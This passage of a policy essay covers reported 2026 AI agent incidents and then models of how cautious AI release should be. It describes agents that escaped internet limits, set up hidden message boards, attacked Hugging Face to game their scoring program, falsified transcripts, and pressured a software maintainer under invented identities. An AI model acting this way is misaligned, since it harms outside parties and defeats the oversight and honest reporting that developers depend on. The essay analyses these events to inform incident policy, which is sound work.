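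There are probably more cases. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and he himself counts more than 80. His company stands to gain from alarm about agents, but an independent expert cited by Mint also suspects that some incidents remain undetected or undisclosed.

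### The warnings before Hugging Face

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings in the weeks before the breach and failed to act on others. In May, agents doing ordinary tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet, tried to get around the limits on their internet access when they could not reach files they needed. By 26 May some had succeeded. Around that time, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

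On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking evaluation. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert came on 5 July, after agents had taken control of an internal service and overloaded it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the software's maker. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and they soon found another weakness nobody had known about.

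OpenAI had repaired the software without stopping the agents from looking for ways around their limits. The owner of Three Mile Island had made a similar mistake after the plant's relief valve first stuck open. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incidents also did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. The warnings of May and June only had to be passed on within OpenAI, while the Davis-Besse warning before the Three Mile Island accident had to pass from one company to another.

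### What the investigators could see

OpenAI's own investigators, who had the widest view, searched millions of records of earlier training and evaluation runs. The security company CrowdStrike checked their main findings. The investigators' report was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also invited METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Three people conducted the joint inquiry and spent six days at OpenAI. The company had first planned on two days but invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out. They read about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*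 (2026).

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The inquiry did not cover the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. They state that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

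METR and Redwood concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

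OpenAI blamed the attack on a "rare and unexpected" combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This combination explains the size of the attack better than it explains the agents' behaviour. Agents had tried to escape their limits in May, on tasks unrelated to hacking, and several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least that month. If the behaviour was common, removing the impossible tasks from one evaluation would not be enough to stop it.

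The three outside investigators could not read all of the more than 1,000 very long transcripts themselves, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledged that the model made errors, often described events from the point of view of the agents involved, and might have misled them without their noticing. Most transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them.

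METR also wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and I see no reason in its account to doubt that, but the admission shows how voluntary access can affect an investigator. The NTSB, by contrast, does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash or publish its findings.

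A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for AI investigators to have the same access and editorial independence, required by law if the companies refuse.

METR wants deeper inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would correct it. The 2026 inquiry established what the agents did but left OpenAI to assess its own fixes.

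### What changed, and the September incident

OpenAI stopped the hacking evaluation on 20 July and by 29 July had shut down the research model mainly responsible, along with closely related models. In the longer term, it plans to tighten security around research systems, monitor more closely what agents write as they reason, change training, and handle incidents through a central process.

On 20 September, less than four weeks into the plan, an agent escaped its limits again. During a training run, it got around the restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, disclosed the incident within the week and paused other work with its most capable models.

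OpenAI seems to have learned how to respond to a suspicious run. Its staff let one continue in June, but in September the company stopped one and soon told the public. It either had not learned the lesson about containment or had not finished applying it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* (in Russian) reports that OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents interacted in unforeseen ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Census Bureau.

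Anthropic has now cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger barrier than an instruction not to submit forms. But Anthropic had allowed access in some tests to see how Claude handles real websites, and simulated ones may not reveal the same faults. One of the July cases was somewhat encouraging because an unreleased model stopped its attack after identifying the target as a real organisation. Anthropic said it would need more testing to be sure that this was progress.

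In a follow-up letter, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs from its tests, which the company had not answered when he first asked in August. He also asked whether Anthropic would delay similar training runs until METR finished an independent review, and pointed out that OpenAI had already published its full report.

### Accidents that a later release would not prevent

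All five cases came from a developer's own work on its models, not customers' use of them. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a later release date would not have stopped them. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. METR thought those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

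According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic argued that developers test models for safety before release because nobody yet knows what a new model can do. That is a fair reason to test, but also a reason to expect surprises during the tests. Developers remove safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities, so they may run its most dangerous version before they know how dangerous it is.

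Longer testing can add to the risk. If each week of testing carries a 1 per cent chance that an agent escapes and harms someone outside, the chance is about 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 18 per cent over twenty. A cautious developer therefore needs to contain its tests before extending them. The added risk doesn't justify releasing the model early, because customers would then run it too.

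Independent testers need good containment as much as developers do, because accidents can happen in their tests too. According to the first letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge.

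### What companies must report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is understandable, because under the law loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

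SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on another company by hundreds of agents, some of which falsified their own records, arguably came close to meeting these conditions. However, the threshold is so high that it will usually exclude the small accidents Altman wants the industry to learn from.

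The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. However, GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. A rival could therefore repeat the mistake even though EU officials already had a report that might have prevented it.

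The American government responded to Anthropic's October disclosures. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) TVN24's Polish report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes that the force warned it would not tolerate late reports but named no penalties or means of enforcement.

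A week later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on accidents during training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

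Under these definitions, the events of 26 May were probably already a control incident, which would have given OpenAI a reason to report them six weeks before the breach. The guidance excludes cases in which an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, but investigators may not know at first whether an agent misbehaved on its own or was attacked.

The ten recommended practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include keeping logs that an agent cannot alter and preserving the model and its test environment as far as an investigation needs them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share near misses with NIST and the NSA, and that senior leaders should approve the risks before a run starts or resumes. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have been a good occasion for that approval.

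A TechRadar article objects that the guidance is written for developers, although none of the listed victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police needed to know what to look for and whom to call. The NIST centre that would receive the reports is also weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. AI companies have less reason to confide in a centre so close to the White House than pilots had to confide in NASA.

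NIST has since announced plans to revise its general advice on computer incidents and to study what AI companies should report, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Those documents will also be guidance rather than law.

### GovAI's recommendations and the ROOT CAUSE Act

On 18 November two members of Congress, the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill would set up a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, find their causes and recommend changes. Like the NTSB, the board could not enforce its recommendations, and its reviews would not assign liability. A majority of its members would have to vote for an investigation.

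The Hugging Face breach might well qualify, but a false police tip or a visa application probably would not, since neither is a major cyber incident. The board would also sit inside an agency that helps write the guidance, so it would be less independent of that agency than the NTSB is of the FAA. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

GovAI made seven recommendations two months before the bill. The guidance and the November bills match some of them, at least on paper:

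| GovAI's recommendation | Closest American measure |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Federal guidance asks for them, voluntarily |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Federal guidance covers training and evaluation, voluntarily |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | ROOT CAUSE Act, for major cyber incidents |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | AI INSIGHT Act, for agents on federal networks |
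| Specify what data developers must keep | Federal guidance describes it, voluntarily |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | ROOT CAUSE Act reviews would not assign liability |
| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | Federal guidance recommends repairs before a restart |

The AI INSIGHT Act, introduced on the same day, would require agencies to identify and monitor the agents on their networks. Hugging Face's experience shows why this matters, because the company knew about the intrusion before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. GovAI's last recommendation is the furthest from being met. OpenAI had already published a plan of repairs when its September incident happened, and no outside body was responsible for checking its progress.

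### Whether to protect companies that report

A company has good reason to fear that its own incident reports will be used against it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Other developers need this information to prevent the next accident, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor can use it too. OpenAI's admission that staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue is one of the most useful parts of its report, but it would also help a lawyer trying to show negligence.

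The White House has made it riskier for AI companies to be open about accidents. In its October statement, it demanded full transparency from Anthropic but called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and said it expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement. Executives may well now consult a lawyer before reporting a near miss that nobody outside the company has noticed.

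A safe harbour would reduce that fear, which is why GovAI wants governments to try one. The main objection is that a careless company could harm somebody, report it promptly and leave the victim to bear the loss. A safe harbour also gives companies little incentive to report unless they would otherwise face a penalty, and the White House has not specified one.

Governments could bar plaintiffs from using a company's incident report as evidence, as American law does with the NTSB's accident reports, but still let them use the company's logs and question its staff. Hugging Face could then seek compensation, though it would have to gather more of the evidence itself. Governments could also limit protection from fines to near misses, where there is no victim to compensate. Near misses are the easiest incidents to hide, and Altman's hope of learning from small failures depends most on reports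 of them.

The law would also have to specify when the reporting period starts. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, but 81 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic would have qualified for protection under a ten-day limit counted from discovery, but a company that never looked through its transcripts would never miss that deadline. If the limit were counted from the event, Anthropic would have lost its protection before it found the tip, and would have had less reason to search old records. The aviation programme counts from when a person knew, or should have known, about the violation. A similar rule for AI would require somebody to decide how closely a developer should watch its agents.

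## How much caution before release: benefits, delay and irreversible harm

Incident reports help a developer only after something has gone wrong. Before releasing a system, the developer has to decide how many accidents to risk for the benefits and the lessons. Political scientists and economists have studied such decisions for decades, and several have applied their methods to AI.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

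*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is a classic defence of learning from error. Wildavsky opposed "trial without error", a rule that nobody may introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. People discover many of those problems only by using the technology, so the rule, applied strictly, would forbid almost everything new. He preferred trial and error, in which people accept small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones.

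Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, predicting particular dangers and preventing them, from resilience, the ability to recover from dangers that nobody predicted. A hospital that spends its whole security budget on blocking one known kind of computer attack is relying on anticipation. Good backups would also let it recover from attacks that nobody has thought of. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

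He also argued that a ban can make people less safe. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he warned that if regulators banned a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, people might replace it with one that scientists knew much less about. AI developers take a similar risk whenever they replace a model whose faults they know with a new one that did better in tests.

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". But Wildavsky doubted that modern life had become so dangerous. In a letter written four days after the accident at Three Mile Island (Wildavsky, 1979, *Trial Without Error*), he denied that the accident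 refuted his view and suggested that people's fear of risk had grown more than the risks themselves.

Opponents of AI regulation still use Wildavsky's argument. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited him against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the right safety measures (AEI, 2024). But the bill mainly concerned mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, so Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm may well cover it.

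### Three ways to release the same system

In an invented example, a developer has finished a new AI system. Each year of delay in releasing it loses society 1 unit of benefits, which could be a billion dollars. There is a 10 per cent chance that the system has a serious flaw, which would cause a loss of 100 units if everyone used the system. If the developer finds the flaw in time, repairing it costs nothing.

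Releasing the system to everyone now costs 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. If the developer instead tests it privately for a year, with an even chance of finding the flaw, the cost is

1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 6.

The developer could also give the system to 1 per cent of users for a year. Suppose their use reveals the flaw nine times out of ten and causes only 1 per cent of the full loss. The other 99 per cent of users lose a year of benefits, so the cost is

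0.99 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 2.08.

This staged release is by far the cheapest choice, because real use finds more than private testing and few people are exposed. However, some flaws could cause the full loss even if only a few people use the system. For example, an agent that escaped its developer's control could do as much damage from one customer's computer as from a million. In that case the staged release costs 0.99 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.99, which makes it the worst choice:

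| Strategy | Benefits lost | Expected loss from the flaw | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Test privately for a year | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Release to 1% for a year, small loss | 0.99 | 1.09 | 2.08 |
| Release to 1% for a year, full loss | 0.99 | 10 | 10.99 |

Many flaws will fall in between. With these numbers, the staged release is better than private testing if the trial would cause less than about 45 per cent of the full loss. A developer can therefore underestimate the damage from a trial by quite a lot and still be right to run it.

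The ranking also depends on how likely the flaw is. If the chance is 1 per cent instead of 10, immediate release costs 1 on average, the staged release 1.1 and private testing 1.5, so the developer should release at once. A developer that faces the original 10 per cent chance but would pay only a tenth of the loss has the same three average costs. It would save money by releasing immediately, although the average cost to society would be 10.

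Repairs can fail, as OpenAI found when an agent escaped again in September. If half of them fail in this example, the total loss is about 6.6 for the staged release and 8.5 for private testing. Both are still better than immediate release, but by much less.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a policy with the same structure. A regulator decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must try it in a sandbox, a limited trial under supervision. After the trial, the regulator decides whether the developer may release it or must withdraw it. They argue that a tax on harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them expects. A sandbox helps only if the trial itself cannot cause the full loss.

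### The value of keeping an option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why a project that looks worthwhile may still be worth postponing. They considered decisions such as whether to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards.

Suppose a government could build a dam in such a valley. The dam would bring a benefit of 1 in its first year and then, with equal chances, turn out to be worth either 20 more or 18 less than the untouched valley. Building now is worth 1 + (20 − 18)/2 = 2 on average, which is better than never building. But if the government waits a year and learns which case is true, it can build only in the good case. Waiting is worth 20/2 = 10 on average, even without the first year's benefit.

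The OECD defines the quasi-option value as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. Here it is 9, because a government that waited without learning anything would get only 1. Economists who study investment use a slightly different measure, which compares waiting with building now and comes to 8. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes this measure as the net value of preservation.

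Waiting is better only because the government would learn something in the meantime and could not undo a mistake. If it could remove the dam at no cost, it should build now and take the dam down in the bad case. That plan is worth 11. If it would learn nothing by waiting, it should also build now.

The argument for waiting is therefore much weaker for a chatbot that its developer can withdraw than for downloadable models, which nobody can recall, or systems that might resist correction. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example when patients die waiting for a cure. Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that people can learn while they wait, whereas Wildavsky thought they learned mostly by using a technology.

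### A speed limit for new technology

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning through use and learning by waiting in one model. A firm decides how widely to use a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it learns more about which as it expands and as time passes. The two ways of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for years, as with the heart attacks that Vioxx caused. The firm cannot reverse an expansion, so learning through use is risky, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

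The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because others bear much of the harm or because it would keep an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator does not know exactly how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's. It therefore judges each rule by its average result for society in the least favourable case, and looks for the rule with the best such result.

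Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that an adaptive speed limit gives this guarantee. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, given only the information it has. It forbids the firm to go faster and revises the limit as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a million users in the first year and, if nobody has found a serious flaw by then, 20 million in the second.

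The proof relies on the firm liking risk more than society does. In the least favourable case the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, so no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. If the firm does know more, it may choose to stay below the limit, for instance because it has found a worrying fault. Such a firm would slow down only when society would also want it to, so the regulator loses nothing by letting it go more slowly. The regulator should not tax the firm for expanding within the limit either. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper that considers only learning through use, explains that such a rule keeps a firm as responsive as possible to new information.

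The second theorem applies to technologies with a finite number of possible levels of use. It shows that, among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to give in can act in ways that make it do so.

The theorems support having a speed limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it. Their model leaves out races between rivals because it has only one firm, and it assumes that this firm cannot break the limit. It also assumes that expansion is irreversible, which makes the theorems less relevant to a chatbot that its developer can switch off. The theorems do show that the limit still works if society uses the extra time to make a bad technology safer, for example through safety research.

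In a version of the paper dated 2 June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach shows how quickly a judgement based on the absence of past harm can become outdated, though one breach does not show that the world should have paused in 2023.

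### Why faster progress could justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can use the old technology or the new one. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back, and the harm there is permanent. People should think a disaster less likely the longer the technology exists without one.

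Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, *d* the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N, and *p* the chance that a disaster happens this year and the sector cannot switch back. In a simple version of the model, the sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > *p* × [O/(ρ − *g*O) + (*d* − 1)N/(ρ − *g*N)].

The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the expected loss, which is the old output the sector would give up plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value later years, and *g*O and *g*N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. Dividing by ρ minus the growth rate adds up the discounted amounts for all future years.

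In the main example, the old and new technologies start equally good, but the old one grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. The discount rate is 4 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

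After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming has fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent, and the new technology produces about 13 per cent more than the old one. The expected loss is about 11 per cent of the old output in the least dangerous sector and 78 per cent in the most dangerous, so only the least dangerous sector should have adopted the technology by then. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year.

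In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and the damage keeps growing at the technology's own rate. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows forever at 2.6 per cent has a present value of about 71. At 3.8 per cent growth, the present value is 500, because the growth rate is then very close to the discount rate. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less compared with the very large benefits later on.

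The result therefore depends heavily on the damage being permanent and larger than the technology's output. If people could end the damage after ten years, much of the case for waiting 60 years would disappear. When the damage is smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The result also depends on the starting point. Partly because the new technology is at first no better than the old, the formula above implies that no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first 9 in the faster one.

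Acemoglu and Lensman's most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology. They defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But nobody would have learned what long private conversations with chatbots do to vulnerable users if chatbots had never been used. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would support trying the technology in a few sectors first, but note that it might also increase the risk.

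In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In one variation, a company bears only the square root of the damage to society, so it loses about 2.2 when society loses 5. Under the formula, companies would then complete adoption about 12 years too early in the slower case. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, a social media platform might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until there is better evidence that it is safe. An AI developer could do something similar by letting its agents edit documents long before they control power stations, though it may not be able to enforce this once customers connect the agents to other software.

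### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent risk each year of killing everyone. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

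He starts from the value Americans seem to put on a year of life, which is about $250,000. A person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio of the two is about six. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. In his model, they should keep using the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10%/1% = 10.

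How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today's, and it reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times higher. Consumption takes 40 years to grow that much, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

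Most people would find this gamble appalling, and Jones prefers models in which wellbeing has an upper limit. Economists use a number called γ to describe how quickly the benefits of extra consumption fall. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, and wellbeing has an upper limit when it is above 1. With γ = 2, the ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent, so people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all in any of these cases, because the ratio is already above 5.

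In his second model, the whole risk comes at once when people start using the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| What the AI provides | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. Halving the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent would double life expectancy to 200 years in this model. People with a lower discount rate, who care more about the distant future, should accept less risk for wealth alone but far more for longer lives. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth and a very low discount rate, the acceptable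 risk is 3.1 per cent without the longer lives and 91 per cent with them.

These figures do not by themselves justify releasing a dangerous system. Jones compares using the AI now with never using it, and he treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Jones also says it may be best to wait if people can make the AI safer in the meantime.

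Adding such a delay to his second model makes a large difference. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent today, γ is 2, and the AI would halve the death rate. The risk is well below the 29 per cent limit, so using the AI now is better than never using it. But waiting a year is better still if a year of safety research would lower the risk to about 9.5 per cent. A ten-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to 5 per cent.

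Developers and governments can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile even if people placed no value on future generations.

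### When the first failure is final

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody can learn to control superintelligence by trial and error. Developers can study and correct the failures of AI systems that are too weak to overpower people. But at some point a system may become able to stop people from correcting it. If developers have made a mistake with that system, they will not survive to learn from it.

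Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they argue that all these experiments take place before the conditions change. A weak system with the goal of escaping has little chance of succeeding, so it may behave well for reasons that will not apply to a stronger one. De Havilland made a similar mistake with the Comet when it tested a fuselage that an earlier test had made stronger than the ones carrying passengers. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties would be impossible to solve if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

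A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot physically repair it after launch. They can send it software updates, but only while its antenna works. In 1982 NASA lost contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars after an update overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna. Developers who plan to correct an AI system after release also depend on the system continuing to accept corrections.

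The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first. If the ability to deceive and resist people grows gradually, clumsy attempts should appear long before successful ones. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try. If it refers to the first AI system with general abilities, the claim is implausible, because such a system might be far too weak to overpower everyone. If it refers to the first system that could overpower everyone, developers will probably have studied many weaker ones, and may have used some to help with safety research.

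The accidents of 2026 partly support this reply. The early escapes of OpenAI's agents, and the records some of them falsified, were useful warnings about behaviour that would be far more dangerous in a stronger system. But OpenAI let its tests continue despite several warnings before the breach. Investigators may also have missed some deception, and a more capable system would have more reason to wait until it could succeed. Developers will probably get chances to learn, but they may not use them in time.

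People who oppose delay add that people would die while waiting for AI that could have saved them. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could immediately prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would allow 30 million preventable deaths, equal to about 0.4 per cent of the people alive today. On this simple count, the delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. This is close to the result from Jones's model above. If AI prevented 1 per cent of deaths, the delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.0075 percentage points.

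We can't settle the question with either number, because nobody knows how much a year of delay would improve safety. Some delays might not improve it at all, for example if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. Still, the calculation shows that the deaths caused by waiting are a strong argument against an open-ended delay, and a much weaker one against a short delay that developers use to solve a known safety problem.

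### Accepting ordinary accidents while ruling out catastrophes

Altman accepts hacks, scams and misuse but not catastrophes. This is reasonable if developers can prevent catastrophes while allowing smaller harms, as is often possible in other industries. Even a plane crash that kills everyone aboard cannot bring down every other aircraft, so regulators can accept a small number of crashes without risking a much larger disaster.

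Computer attacks have no such natural limit. The skills that let an agent break into Hugging Face might let it break into a hospital or a power company, and the harm depends on which system it reaches and how well the owner has protected it. Suppose AI-assisted hacks cause at least $1 million of damage 1,000 times a year, and hacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare. Then one hack a year would cost at least $1 billion, and one every hundred years would cost at least $100 billion, a sum the AI Risk Initiative gives as an example of a catastrophe.

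If society accepts ten times as many hacks of every size, it should expect a $100 billion hack every ten years instead of every hundred. The chance of at least one in a decade would rise from about 10 per cent to 63 per cent. Catastrophes would become more common along with ordinary accidents, even though nobody had decided to accept more catastrophes.

Developers and their customers can break this link by limiting how far a failure can spread. A bank can cap what an agent may transfer, and a power company can keep its control systems off the internet. Someone willing to accept scams but not catastrophes should insist on such limits, which still let people use the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, any chance of very large damage also justifies a longer delay, even when the expected damage is small.

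These limits would help less against a loss of control, since a sufficiently capable system might get around them, and it is hard to tell in advance which systems could. A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule used for self-driving cars, even 300 years without one would rule out only a yearly risk above about 1 per cent. Before releasing a system that might cause irreversible harm, developers would therefore need other evidence, such as strictly contained tests of whether the system tries to evade correction and whether it could succeed.

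## What AI developers' release rules allow, and how competition changes them

The largest AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out the dangers they test for and what they must do before releasing a model that poses them. The frameworks cover catastrophes and mostly leave out the scams and ordinary hacks that Altman is willing to accept. Companies began writing them voluntarily in 2023 and can rewrite them at any time.

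### What the frameworks require

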